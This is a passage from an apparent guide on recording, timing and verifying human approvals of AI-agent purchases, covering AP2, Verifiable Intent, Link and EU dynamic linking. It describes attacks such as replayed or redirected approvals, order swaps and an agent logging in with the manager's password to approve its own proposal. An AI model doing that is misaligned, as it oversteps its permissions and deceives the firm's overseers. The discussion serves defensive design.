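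Both receipts must include the time, but AP2's list of mandate fields makes the creation time optional. A firm should make sure its approval system fills in the creation time. Otherwise, it may be easier to establish when Fernhill accepted the order than when the manager approved it.

### How would someone check the record in a dispute?

Suppose Fernhill charges for 30 seats and claims that the manager agreed to them. An investigator would start by collecting the documents. According to AP2, the agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. For the payment mandate and its receipt, the investigator could also ask the wallet, the card network or the payment processor. AP2 then requires these checks:

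1. Verify the checkout mandate, including its signature, under the rules that Fernhill should have applied before accepting the order.
2. Compute the hash of Fernhill's checkout again instead of trusting the one in the mandate.
3. Confirm that Fernhill's receipt contains the hash of this checkout mandate.
4. Confirm that the payment mandate refers to the same checkout.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of this payment mandate.

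If everything matches and the checkout lists 25 seats, Fernhill's claim contradicts what it signed. Fernhill would have to produce another mandate for the extra five.

Even a change in spacing alters the hash, so a check can fail without any fraud. AP2 therefore advises storing the mandates in their original encoded form. A firm that keeps only a PDF of the contract can't repeat the checks later.

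AP2's designers consider mandates that pass these checks usable as evidence of what the user saw, which slightly overstates what the mandates prove. The signature covers the terms, but a trusted surface could have displayed the renewal clause in tiny print or far down the page. The firm should keep an image of the screen with the mandates to show how the terms were displayed.

An ordinary online checkout won't produce mandates. The supplier may have only an order and a card payment, so the firm needs to keep its own record of the approval.

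### Who vouches for the manager?

AP2 has two ways to prove that a person approved a mandate. In the first, an issuer such as the manager's bank gives her a digital credential tied to her own signing key, and the trusted surface signs with that key after she approves. In the second, the agent's provider runs the trusted surface and, in AP2's example, signs with the provider's key. The signature is then the provider's statement that the manager approved.

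| | The manager's own key | The agent provider's key |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Fernhill has to trust | The issuer of her credential | The agent's provider |
| What the signature shows | Somebody able to use her key approved this deal | The provider vouches that its user approved this deal |
| Where to look if she denies it | Her device and the issuer's records | The provider's login and approval records |

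The manager's own key is better evidence because the agent's provider can't produce her signature without it. But Fernhill still relies on the issuer to ensure that the trusted surface prompts her before signing. Relying on the provider's word is easier to arrange because nobody has to issue a credential beforehand, and it may be good enough for buying a pair of shoes. A firm that uses this method for a $12,000 contract should at least find out how long the provider keeps its login records.

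Even the manager's own key may reveal little about her. In AP2's example, the credential shows the merchant the last four digits of a card, the card network and an ID number. The issuer can presumably match the ID to an account, but a company card may be in the finance director's name. Frances Zelazny of Prove, which sells identity checks, told a FIDO Alliance conference that credit cards aren't strongly bound to an identity, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

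An investigator could also mistake the agent's signature for a person's, because a closed mandate has the same fields whether the manager approved that exact deal herself or the agent signed it under a standing permission. The firm's record should state which of these happened.

### Mastercard's chain from issuer to user to agent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, arranges similar evidence in up to three layers:

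1. The card issuer or another credential provider signs a statement with the user's email address, the last four digits of her card and the public key of her device.
2. The user's device signs what she has authorised. For an exact deal, this is the final checkout and payment. For a standing permission, it is a set of limits and the agent's public key.
3. Under a standing permission, the agent signs the deal it has chosen. It sends the payment details to the card network and the checkout to the merchant.

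Each layer contains the key needed to check the next. A bank would first verify the issuer's signature, then take the device's key from the issuer's signed statement and use it to verify the user's signature.

The manager's approval of the 25 seats would need only the first two layers. Since her layer contains no agent key, the agent can pass the documents on but can't sign a deal of its own. However, these two layers don't have to identify the agent, so if the firm runs several, it should record separately which one made the proposal.

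The email address makes the first layer more informative than AP2's sample credential, although several people could share an address like "purchasing@". Under a standing permission, software can compare the amount and the merchant with the user's limits. Mastercard treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information, so an agent could still buy the wrong software even if every signature in the chain is valid.

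In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), expects the resulting audit trail to help everyone settle disputes quickly and fairly. But the specification covers only the evidence and leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so someone else will have to write the rules for using that evidence.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it is working on both designs. Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that defines consent and delegation, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that provides evidence of them. The alliance says its payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. A second group covers how agents log in on a user's behalf, including how to distinguish actions the user starts from those the agent starts.

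According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group will evaluate the two contributions and develop them further, so the eventual standard may differ from both. A firm that adopts AP2 now should keep the software that reads its old mandates. AP2 puts a version number in each mandate's type, so the firm will at least be able to tell which rules apply.

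American Express published a competing design, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer authenticates herself and approves her instructions, and the system creates an ID and a token that represent them. The card issuer gets this information before the agent buys anything, so the issuer could compare the purchase with the instructions in time to stop it. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework has no live integrations yet.

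American Express also warns that a request for something "best" or "really nice" may be impossible to verify. A limit such as "no more than $45 a seat" is far easier to check against an order, so employees have good reason to give their agents specific instructions.

### What does a fingerprint show?

Link requires users to approve with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan rather than a password, so that only a human can approve. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent may have learned the manager's password while working for her.

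The manager's device checks the fingerprint locally and sends the server only a cryptographic statement, according to Biometric Update's *Intercede brings passkeys to Windows, applications and VPNs*. Keeping the fingerprint out of the record protects her privacy, but the record then shows only that her device accepted somebody's fingerprint.

The person who unlocks the manager's passkey is usually the manager. But her phone may also hold her husband's fingerprint, and many phones let a PIN unlock a passkey, so a colleague who knows the PIN might be able to approve too. Some passkeys sync between devices, and for those the approval app has to record which device the manager used.

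Link also tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount. The manager's fingerprint approval of a $1,000 request for the first month is therefore very weak evidence that the manager accepted a year's contract.

Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, raised a related concern at the FIDO Alliance conference. According to Biometric Update, he worries that an agent can show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified what the user specifically wanted. His company sells products to address this problem, but the $1,000 request shows that the problem is real.

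Link's records are more useful for working out what happened after an approval, because its transaction history includes a log of the agent's actions. Link advises users whose purchase didn't go through to check the merchant's order history, since an approval doesn't guarantee an order. Even a pending charge doesn't always mean the merchant has received payment.

### Who counts as an approver in a firm?

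AP2's glossary defines the user as the person who starts the task and provides the financial authority. For the software seats, the employee asks for the software, but the manager has the authority to spend the money. AP2's mandates have no standard fields for an approver's name, role or approval limit.

Other standards don't fill this gap either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. For now, a firm needs its own record of the approver. The record can include the hash of the supplier's checkout, so that an auditor can match it to the mandates.

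The record should give the approver's name and a permanent staff number, since two employees may have the same name. It should also give her role and approval limit on the day she gave the approval. Suppose the manager could approve up to $20,000 in December 2026, but the firm cut her limit to $10,000 the following March. An auditor who looked up only the new limit would wrongly conclude that any December approval above $10,000 had exceeded her authority.

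The system should also record which figure it compared with the limit. The $12,000 commitment is within the $20,000 limit, but the two-year total of $24,840 is not.

For a purchase this large, the person who asks for it shouldn't also approve it. An agent can make it easier to break this rule unnoticed. If the employee tells the agent to find software and then approves its proposal, the log shows a request from the agent and an approval from a person, even though the same employee made both decisions. The system should look up who gave the agent its task and block that person from approving the purchase.

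When a manager is away, her deputy should approve commitments under his own name and with his own fingerprint. The record should show who appointed him, for which dates and up to what amount. If she gives him her PIN instead, the record will name her as the approver of commitments that he approved.

Some firms require two people to approve large contracts. Each should sign separately, and the system should check that both approved a checkout with the same hash before it releases the card. Otherwise, it might release the card after the manager approves a contract with 30 days' notice on Monday and the finance director approves a version with 90 days' notice on Tuesday.

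A shared account can't count as an approver. If five people use the "purchasing" account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them approved the deal. An account that the agent can use is worse, because the approval may not have involved a person.

Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes agents on shopping websites that collect a customer's password and one-time code and log in as her. The website's logs then show only the customer. If an agent could log in to the firm's approval system as the manager, it could propose the $12,000 contract and approve it in the manager's name.

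South recommends that agents prove what their users have authorised while remaining distinguishable from those users. Descope's product follows this approach by identifying the customer and the agent separately in every log entry. A firm should go further for approvals and reject any that came from the agent's account or that the agent could have made with someone else's password.

Sellers need similar records. AP2's mandates cover purchases, so when a supervisor lets a shop's agent promise a $300 refund, the shop has to log her approval itself. It should also keep the exact message the agent sent the customer, in case the agent promised more than she approved.

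### A sample record

For the 25 seats, the firm's record could look like this, with invented people and reference numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved this exact deal, not a standing permission |
| Commitment | US$12,000: 25 seats of Fernhill Planner for 12 months from 1 January 2027 |
| Renewal shown | 12 months at up to 7% more, unless cancelled by 2 December 2027 |
| Counterparty | Fernhill Software Inc. |
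| Approver | Maria Lindqvist, staff number 1184, operations manager |
| Authority | Software up to US$20,000, under the purchasing policy of 1 September 2026. Figure compared: US$12,000. |
| Deputy or second approver | Neither needed |
| Requested by | Tom Okafor, staff number 2057 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 2, working on request 3381 |
| What the approver saw | Saved image of the screen, with the full contract attached |
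| Supplier's document | Checkout signed by Fernhill, hash beginning 7f3a91 |
| Time | Screen opened at 10:38 and approved at 10:42 on 16 December 2026, New York time |
| Device | Company phone 417, passkey |
| Order | Fernhill accepted at 10:43, order FS-20418 |
| Payment | First US$1,000 paid on 1 January 2027 |
| Delivery | 25 accounts opened on 1 January 2027 |

With this record, the new manager can see within a minute or two that his predecessor approved the renewal terms and that the deadline for cancelling has passed. He may still dislike the contract, but he knows whom to ask about it.

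The last three entries didn't exist when Lindqvist approved the deal, so the system should add them later without changing anything above them. It should add corrections the same way. Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the record. AP2 similarly requires the agent's provider to protect its receipts from the agent's language model.

The record can't show that Lindqvist understood the contract. The screen was open for four minutes, but she might have spent three of them on the phone. In Anthropic's coding experiment, most testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. Perfect records of their decisions would have shown who let the command through, but not how many of them had read it.

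### Who keeps the record, and who can see it?

AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep mandates and receipts or how an investigator can obtain them. This could easily cause trouble with a renewal, because by January 2028 the agent's provider might have closed and Fernhill might have deleted its files from 2026. The firm should save its own copies on the day of the purchase and keep them at least until the contract has ended and any dispute is over.

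AP2's designers suggest that a later version could let investigators request a checkout mandate automatically by its transaction ID. EMVCo's draft Intent Services could serve a similar purpose, and EMVCo may add a standard way to identify the agent in a payment, but these are still proposals.

A detailed record also gives away information. Fernhill needs to know that the firm approved the order, but it doesn't need to know that the manager could have approved $20,000. A salesperson with that figure would know roughly how much more to ask for next time. For consumers, the information may be more personal, since a full record of a pharmacy order could reveal an illness to every company that handles the payment.

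AP2 and Verifiable Intent reduce this problem through selective disclosure, which lets the user prove some facts in a signed document without showing the others. The software hashes each fact together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. To reveal the payee, for example, the agent sends the payee's name and its random value. The recipient hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list.

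Without the random values, a company could find a hidden price by hashing $1, $2, $3 and so on until one hash matched. AP2 requires similar protection for the checkout's hash, since payment companies receive it and might otherwise use it to guess what the customer bought.

In AP2, Fernhill would see what the firm is buying, while the wallet and the card network would see the payee, the amount and the card. Both sets of documents contain the same hash, so an investigator can link them. Companies that agreed to share their data could link them in the same way even when there is no dispute, and such agreements are outside AP2's scope.

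Selective disclosure doesn't help with the firm's internal record, which contains everything. The firm should limit who can open it and leave out details that wouldn't help to settle a dispute. The model of the company phone may be worth keeping in case of theft, for example, but the manager's location when she approved the contract usually isn't.

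## How long should an approval last?

An approval needs a time limit because circumstances can change before the agent acts on it. Maria Lindqvist approved the Fernhill contract at 10:42, and Fernhill accepted the order at 10:43. If the agent had lost its connection in between and placed the order three weeks later, the record of her approval would have looked just as valid, but by then the team might have found other software, or the firm might have cut its budget.

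It is easy to set the wrong one, because a purchase can have five clocks running at once:

| Clock | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | How long the seller will honour the price and terms | Until 5 p.m. on Friday 18 December |
| Time to answer | How long the approver has to decide | 30 minutes from the request |
| Approval | How long the agent may act on a yes | 15 minutes from the approval |
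| Payment credential | How long the card or token works | 12 hours from the request |
| Standing permission | How long the agent may buy within set limits without asking | None for this contract, but one for office supplies might run for 30 days |

A message that a request is "valid for 30 minutes" could refer to almost any of the time limits in the table. The seller sets the first limit. The durations shown for the others come from existing products and specifications.

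### What do wallets and specifications allow?

Stripe's developer guide gives a Link customer 30 minutes to answer a request. Link's help page also gives 30 minutes in its instructions for making a purchase, but 10 minutes in its answer about missed notifications. The shorter figure may come from the Stripe tool that agents use to check on a request, which stops checking after 600 seconds by default. It is safer for customers to assume they have 10 minutes.

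The card has a separate time limit from the approval. In Stripe's sample, the agent creates a request at 15:40 on 12 June 2026, and the card works until 03:40 the next morning, which is 12 hours after the request was created, not when it was approved. The card details give an expiry date of June 2029, so a seller who relied on that date would expect the card to work for another three years. Stripe doesn't present 12 hours as a general rule. A Link Pay Token, which works only at certain checkouts, lasts for up to 30 minutes.

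Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), an overview of the draft specification, suggests that the user's signature on an exact deal last about 15 minutes and that a standing permission last between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent chooses a deal under a standing permission, its own signature lasts about 5 minutes.

AP2 sets no fixed period. For an open mandate, it recommends the shortest time that will let the agent finish its task. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation last one hour, which is long enough to buy sneakers that are in stock, but probably not to wait for a pair to drop below $100. For a closed mandate, which covers one exact deal, the expiry time is optional, but a firm should still set one. IETF's *OASNT* (2026), a proposal for tokens that record a person's approval, requires an expiry time, though it is an Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard.

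### What happens when one clock outlasts another?

Suppose the firm's system combined these values, and the agent sent its request at 10:30 on Wednesday 16 December:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The agent sends the request, and the card's 12 hours begin |
| 10:40 | The agent stops checking for an answer |
| 10:42 | Lindqvist approves |
| 10:57 | Her approval lapses |
| 11:00 | The time to answer would have run out |
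| 22:30 | The card stops working |
| 18 December, 17:00 | Fernhill's offer ends |
| 1 January | Fernhill tries to charge the first $1,000 |

The agent gives up two minutes before Lindqvist answers. She thinks she has bought the software, but the agent has recorded that nobody replied. If it sends a second request and she approves that too, the firm could end up with two orders. Link advises customers to contact its support team before they approve another request for a purchase that didn't go through. It would be simpler for the agent to keep checking until the time to answer runs out.

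Between 10:57 and 22:30, the card still works although the approval has lapsed. If the agent reads the answer at 15:00 and places the order, the payment will probably succeed. A seller that accepts ordinary cards can't see the 15-minute limit, so the wallet has to enforce it by switching off the card.

The seller's offer can also expire before the approval request does. If the agent sends its request at 4:45 p.m. on Friday, Lindqvist has until 5:15 to answer, but the price expires at 5:00. Stripe lets the agent set an expiry time for each request, so the agent could match the seller's deadline. But it has to know that deadline, which may appear only in an email.

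Most of these problems disappear if no clock can outlast the one it depends on. IETF's *ACAP* (2026), another Internet-Draft, applies this rule to credentials that one agent passes to another: the new credential expires at the time the agent requested or when the original expires, whichever comes first. Coetzee, in a draft on transaction tokens, similarly limits a token's life to that of the evidence behind it. For purchases, the rule could be:

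**approval ends = the earliest of (time of approval + maximum life, end of the offer, end of the approver's authority)**

If approvals lasted at most one hour, Lindqvist's would end at 11:42 on Wednesday. If she approved at 4:30 p.m. on Friday instead, her approval would end at 5:00, when the offer expires. The end of the approver's authority matters when a deputy is standing in for Lindqvist until a certain date.

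The card should normally expire with the approval, but the contract for 25 seats is an exception. The agent must accept the contract before the approval expires, and the payments are then made over the following year. A 12-hour card would expire two weeks before the first payment. Reserving the money early wouldn't help, because Link gives a seller only seven days to collect an authorised payment.

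The firm needs a payment method that matches the contract. An open payment mandate under AP2 can allow monthly payments and limit both their number and their total, here to 12 payments and $12,000. The mandate would block a thirteenth charge but wouldn't end the contract.

### What if nobody answers?

If a Link customer misses a request, the request expires with no purchase and no charge. An unanswered request has to count as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the agent could send requests while the customer was asleep and wait for them to go through.

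The agent then has to create a new request if the user still wants the item. Stripe applies the same rule after a refusal. The price or stock may have changed while the old request went unanswered, although reviving it would be quicker. A firm could send the new request to a deputy. One reminder is reasonable, but many new requests would add to approval fatigue. Link also warns that repeated retries can create duplicate or stuck requests.

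Under Fernhill's contract, by contrast, the firm buys another year if it doesn't respond by the deadline. The approval system should therefore request a decision on the renewal well before then, perhaps at the start of November. Treating silence as refusal is less obviously safe here, because the agent would be cancelling software that 25 people may use every day. It would be better for Lindqvist to choose the default when she approves the purchase, and for the system to pass an unanswered request to somebody else.

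### Using an approval only once

Suppose Fernhill accepts the order at 10:43, but the connection drops before the agent receives the confirmation. The agent treats the order as failed and sends it again. The signature is genuine, the terms are the same, and the approval hasn't expired, so a seller that checks only those things will accept a second order. The firm now has 50 seats and owes $24,000. An attacker who copied the approval from a log file could do the same on purpose, which security researchers call a replay.

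To prevent an approval from being used twice, the system can put a nonce, a random number it never uses again, in each approval. The party checking the approval records the nonce at the first use and rejects any later copy that contains it. Avalanche's *Security Considerations* describes this protection in x402, a protocol for online payments. The check and the recording have to happen as a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass.

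Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested this defence in a simulation. The researchers, who work at eBay, placed a verifier between simulated agents and a mock seller. As well as the nonce, it checked a hash of the approval's context: the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action. They compared four versions:

| What the verifier checked | Same approval used twice | Approval redirected to another task or seller |
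|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Also single use | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Also context | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Also single use and context | Stopped | Stopped |

A single-use limit can't stop a thief who redirects an approval to the wrong seller before its nonce has been used. A repeated order passes the context check because it has the same context as the first. With both protections, the verifier stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, mostly to check the signature, which a seller has to do anyway.

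The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because Lan and colleagues tested fixed rules on attacks that the rules exist to block. The results show that the design works and adds little overhead, but not how often agents repeat orders in practice. They also acknowledge that the verifier can't stop an agent that someone has tricked into obtaining a valid approval for the wrong purchase.

The system has to store a used nonce for at least as long as the approval would otherwise be valid. The eBay verifier stores each one for 60 seconds and rejects approvals older than that, which would be awkward for a slow checkout. Storing nonces for longer should be practical. The verifier needed about 12 megabytes in a 10-second test, so 15 minutes at the same rate would take roughly 1 gigabyte.

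The researchers' baseline reflects an earlier version of AP2. Version 0.2 ties each payment to one checkout and restricts reuse through signed receipts. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, an agent that receives a receipt for a successful purchase narrows the open mandate, often so far that it can't use the mandate again. The agent also must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one. But much of this depends on the agent. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a firm should choose a wallet that refuses them.

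A single-use approval must still allow the agent to retry an order that failed. If Fernhill rejects the order because of a technical fault, the agent can reasonably try again within the 15 minutes. If it gets no response, it should check with Fernhill whether the order exists before sending another. Stripe makes retries safer by having the agent attach a key that identifies the intended purchase when it creates a request. A repeated call with the same key returns the original response instead of creating a second request. Sellers could handle orders the same way.

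### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose Lindqvist learns at 10:50, before the agent has ordered the software, that the team no longer needs it. She should be able to withdraw her approval with one tap, and the withdrawal should take effect at once. The system should mark the approval as withdrawn and switch off the card before it tells the agent, so that stopping the purchase doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

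A signed approval is difficult to recall, because any copy the agent has already sent will still pass a signature check. The seller or wallet would need to look up whether the approval is still in force. Coetzee's draft provides a status list where a verifier can check whether a token has been revoked. Where no such list exists, a short expiry time limits the damage, because a withdrawn approval with 15 minutes left can be misused for much less time than one with 29 days left.

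Link customers can disconnect an agent, which makes all its outstanding requests and cards expire. This is useful in an emergency, but it also stops purchases the customer still wants. Stripe provides a command to cancel a single unused request, but the agent, not the customer, runs it. For standing permissions, AP2 recommends that the agent give users a way to manage their active mandates.

If Fernhill has already accepted the order, withdrawing the approval doesn't undo the contract. The screen should then show "Already ordered" and explain how to cancel, because "Approval withdrawn" would lead Lindqvist to think the order had been cancelled.

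### Short or long?

A short deadline for answering works for a shopper who has just asked for a pair of shoes and is holding her phone, but Lindqvist could miss it if she is in a two-hour meeting. It may also rush her, because 30 minutes is enough to read the screen but perhaps not to call the supplier or ask finance about the notice period.

Missing a request does little harm while the offer is open, because the agent can ask again. It becomes expensive when the offer is about to end. If the firm missed Fernhill's price and bought the closest alternative at $44 per seat, it would pay $1,200 more per year.

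An approval that lasts too long carries a different risk, which is that the agent may buy something the firm can no longer use. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the software becomes useless to the firm. Leaving a $12,000 approval open for one more day then costs $120 on average. Asking Lindqvist again would take about four minutes, or $2 of her time at $30 an hour.

These considerations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different clocks. Lindqvist can have a full working day to decide, and the agent can have an hour to act once she has. The system should fetch Fernhill's current checkout when she opens the request, so that a proposal from the morning doesn't show her an old price in the afternoon. The following limits would be reasonable starting points, though nobody has tested them:

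| Purchase | Time to answer | Life of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Concert tickets | As long as the seller holds the seats | Until the hold ends |
| The 25 software seats | One working day, or until the offer ends if sooner | 1 hour |

When a contract needs two approvers, the one-hour limit should start when the last person approves, provided that both approve within the time allowed to answer. Otherwise, if Lindqvist approves at 10:42 a.m. and the finance director at 2 p.m., her approval expires before he gives his.

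Standing permissions need to last longer, and people forget them more easily. A firm that lets its agent spend $2,000 a month on a project could lose $12,000 if the permission runs for six months after the project ends. AP2 recommends limiting how long mandates stay active and notifying users even when the agent buys on its own. A 30-day permission would cap this loss at about one month's spending. When it expires, the renewal request should list what the agent bought, since a month without purchases may mean nobody needs the permission any more.

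## Which changes should require a fresh approval?

A time limit doesn't help if the deal changes while the approval is still valid. At 10:42, Lindqvist approves 25 seats at $40 for 12 months, and the agent has an hour to place the order. At 10:50, Fernhill's checkout might show a price of $41, a 90-day notice period or an unfamiliar payee. The agent must then either ask again or treat the new deal as close enough to the one Lindqvist approved.

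The strictest policy is to ask again after any change at all. EU payments law does this for two facts about a payment.

### The EU's rule for payments

When somebody in the EU pays online, her bank usually has to check her identity in two ways, such as a phone she owns and a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a rule called dynamic linking:

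- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee she agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The law lets banks base the codes on one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EBA, the EU's banking authority, allows a bank to create the link at any stage before the payer gives final authorisation.

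If Lindqvist's bank followed this rule and she confirmed a $1,000 payment to Fernhill, the code wouldn't work for $1,001 or $999. According to the EBA's *Dynamic linking*, an answer to a question from the European Banking Federation, the final amount must match the agreed amount whenever the payer knows the final amount in advance.

Under exceptions to the rule, a bank may skip the identity check for online payments of up to €30, within limits on their running total or number, and for payments to payees on a list that the customer has already confirmed. An agent that makes many small purchases may therefore pay without a code, so there would be no code for a change to invalidate.

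One code can also cover a batch of payments, but it must then be specific to the total and the list of payees. If a firm pays $9,000 to one supplier and $3,000 to another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list. A firm's own approval should therefore cover each payment in a batch.

The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that the text now awaits the European Parliament. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date of the vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most provisions. Neither article lists dynamic linking among the main changes. But in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), Scott McInnes, a lawyer at Bird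 & Bird, says the package moves some requirements from secondary rules and guidance into the legislation itself. The wording on dynamic linking could therefore still change.

### When nobody knows the final amount

An exact match between the approved total and the final total is harder to achieve for groceries than for software. In an example from the European Banking Federation, a customer confirms an estimated total, and a supermarket worker later weighs the goods at 4 a.m. and replaces whatever is out of stock. The customer isn't at her computer to confirm a new total, so the order may arrive late or not at all.

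The federation wanted the final amount to be allowed to rise if the customer had agreed to some variation and the increase was within her reasonable expectations. It pointed out that the law already entitles her to a refund of an unreasonable charge. In its *Position on transaction amount tolerance for dynamic linking*, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE also calls for the rule to fit business practice.

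The EBA didn't accept this. When the final amount of a card payment is unknown, the code must be specific to the maximum the customer agreed to. A final charge at or below that maximum can go through on the same code. If the charge is higher, the bank must check the customer's identity again or decline the payment. This applies whether or not the bank has set the money aside in the customer's account.

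The supermarket can still get most of the flexibility it needs by asking for a margin at the start. A household expecting to pay $60 could approve up to $66. If the vegetables bring the total to $63, the order goes through, but a total of $68 requires another approval. The household also knows the most it can be charged, which it wouldn't know if it had approved any total "within reasonable expectations".

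### Comparing the deal before committing

A firm can apply the same strict rule to a whole deal by comparing hashes. For the software seats, it would work like this:

1. The firm chooses the fields that make up the deal: the product, the number of seats, the price, the duration, the renewal terms, the notice period, the delivery date, the seller and the payee.
2. The approval system writes the fields in a fixed order and format and computes their hash.
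3. Lindqvist sees the same fields on the screen and approves. The system stores the fields and the hash with her approval.
4. Just before the agent accepts the contract, ordinary code gets Fernhill's current terms and computes the hash again.
5. If the two hashes match, the agent may go ahead. If they don't, the system blocks the order and withholds the card.

The format has to be fixed because "$40" and "$40.00" are the same price but give different hashes.

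In AP2, the merchant makes this comparison. The merchant is the best party to do so because it controls the terms and can keep them fixed while it compares. If the firm checks Fernhill's website itself, the terms could change before the agent clicks "I agree". AP2 leaves checkout updates to the shopping protocol around it, so that protocol has to provide a way to return a revised offer to the buyer.

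After a mismatch, the system has to compare the stored fields with the new ones to find out what changed. It can then allow harmless changes and send the rest to a person, but only if the firm has decided beforehand which changes are harmless.

### What the comparison misses

If a field isn't included in the hash, changing it doesn't affect the hash. Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, so Fernhill could extend the contract to 24 months or cut the seats to 20, and a code for $1,000 would still work.

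Linked terms have the same problem, because Fernhill can rewrite a web page without changing its address. The system should hash the text of the terms too.

Even "payee" could mean a name or an account number. The EU regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and the EBA accepts an IBAN (international bank account number). A firm should include both the name and the account number in the approval. If it compares only names, a fraudster could keep the name "Fernhill Software Inc." and substitute his own account number.

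The firm should hash only the parts of the page that affect what it gets or owes. A visitor counter or a line saying "12 people are viewing this plan" could change every few seconds, and if it were included, the hashes would never match.

### A payment signature that leaves out the order

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in payments made with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. An agent's mandate may name the merchant, the order, the amount and the company that should submit the payment. But the program that moves the tokens checks only what the wallet signed. In the most common type of payment in the paper's sample, the signature covered the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number, but not the order.

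The researchers compared 12 ways of authorising a payment, some already in use and some built for the study. They worked out which changes each method should stop, then ran 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed payment code. Every trial matched the prediction:

| Change after signing | Methods that allowed it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The payment counts towards a different order at the same price | 7 |
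| The money goes to a different recipient | 4 |
| Somebody other than the chosen company submits the payment | 3 |
| The payment happens after the deadline | 3 |
| The payment is larger than the approved amount | 1 |

Each method is a fixed rule, so a given attack worked against it either every time or never. The table therefore shows which attacks each method allows, not how often anyone uses them.

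To find out which methods people use, the researchers sampled 26,653 payments on the Base network from May to November 2026. In 98.7% of them, anyone who got hold of the signature could have submitted the payment. Those signatures fixed the recipient and the amount, so a thief couldn't have taken the money, but could have delayed the payment or tried to use it for another order at the same price.

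A merchant can prevent such a swap by recording which random number belongs to which order. A merchant that checks only the recipient and the amount can easily confuse two orders. In a comparison of equal 20-second periods, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another from the same payer to the same recipient for the same amount. The researchers observed no swaps. The median payment was only about half a cent, so we can learn little from the sample about how people pay for $12,000 contracts.

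You et al. propose a simple way to tie the signature to the order. The wallet can choose the random number in the signature, so it can use a hash of the deal's terms instead. The merchant then hashes the terms in its own quote and checks that the two hashes match. In otherwise identical trials, this reduced successful order swaps from 300 out of 300 to none. Identical purchases would still need different order numbers so that their hashes differ.

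Controlling who submits the payment usually takes a second step. The wallet names a small program as the recipient, and the program checks the terms and the submitter before forwarding the money to the merchant. In a test, the researchers' version rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. Each payment cost about $0.00018 more than a transfer that only the recipient could submit.

But this second step makes the approval screen less informative. In the researchers' test with MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, the screen showed the forwarding program's address instead of the merchant's. When they changed the order, the only thing that changed on the screen was the long number containing the hash, which a person can't use to read the order. The design therefore depends on trusted software to show the person the deal and compute the hash from it.

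### What does Link allow?

If a seller tries to charge more than a Link customer approved, the agent must create a new request for the correct amount, and the customer must approve again before her card covers it. Stripe describes no such step for a lower charge.

Stripe's instructions don't make clear whether an agent could change only the seller or the items and keep the original approval. The command that raises the amount can also change the seller's web address, the currency, the payment method, the items and the totals. Stripe says this lets the agent correct what the customer sees, but mentions a new approval only for a higher amount.

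A change of currency can raise the charge without changing the number the agent submits. The agent writes $35 as 3500, meaning cents. If it changed only the currency to pounds, the customer would pay £35, which is considerably more. Link may well block this change or ask for approval again, but a developer should test that before relying on it.

### Where does a tolerance start?

Many purchasing systems let the final price differ from the approved one by a small percentage, known as a tolerance. This saves people from approving an order twice because of a minor delivery charge. It works only if the system measures every change from the approved price. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and Fernhill raises its price three times before the agent places the order:

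| New total | Measured from the previous price | Measured from the approved $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $12,600 | Allowed | Allowed |
| $13,230 | Allowed | Refused |
| $13,891.50 | Allowed | Refused |

If the system measures each increase from the previous price, the total rises by almost 16% even though no single step exceeds 5%. If it measures from the approved price instead, the firm can pay at most $12,600.

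A tolerance shouldn't extend the approver's authority. Lindqvist can approve software up to $20,000, so a contract for $19,500 is within her limit, but a 5% increase would bring it to $20,475. The system should stop at $20,000 even though the tolerance would allow more. The firm should also keep its tolerance private, because a supplier that knows it has a reason to add just under 5% to every order.

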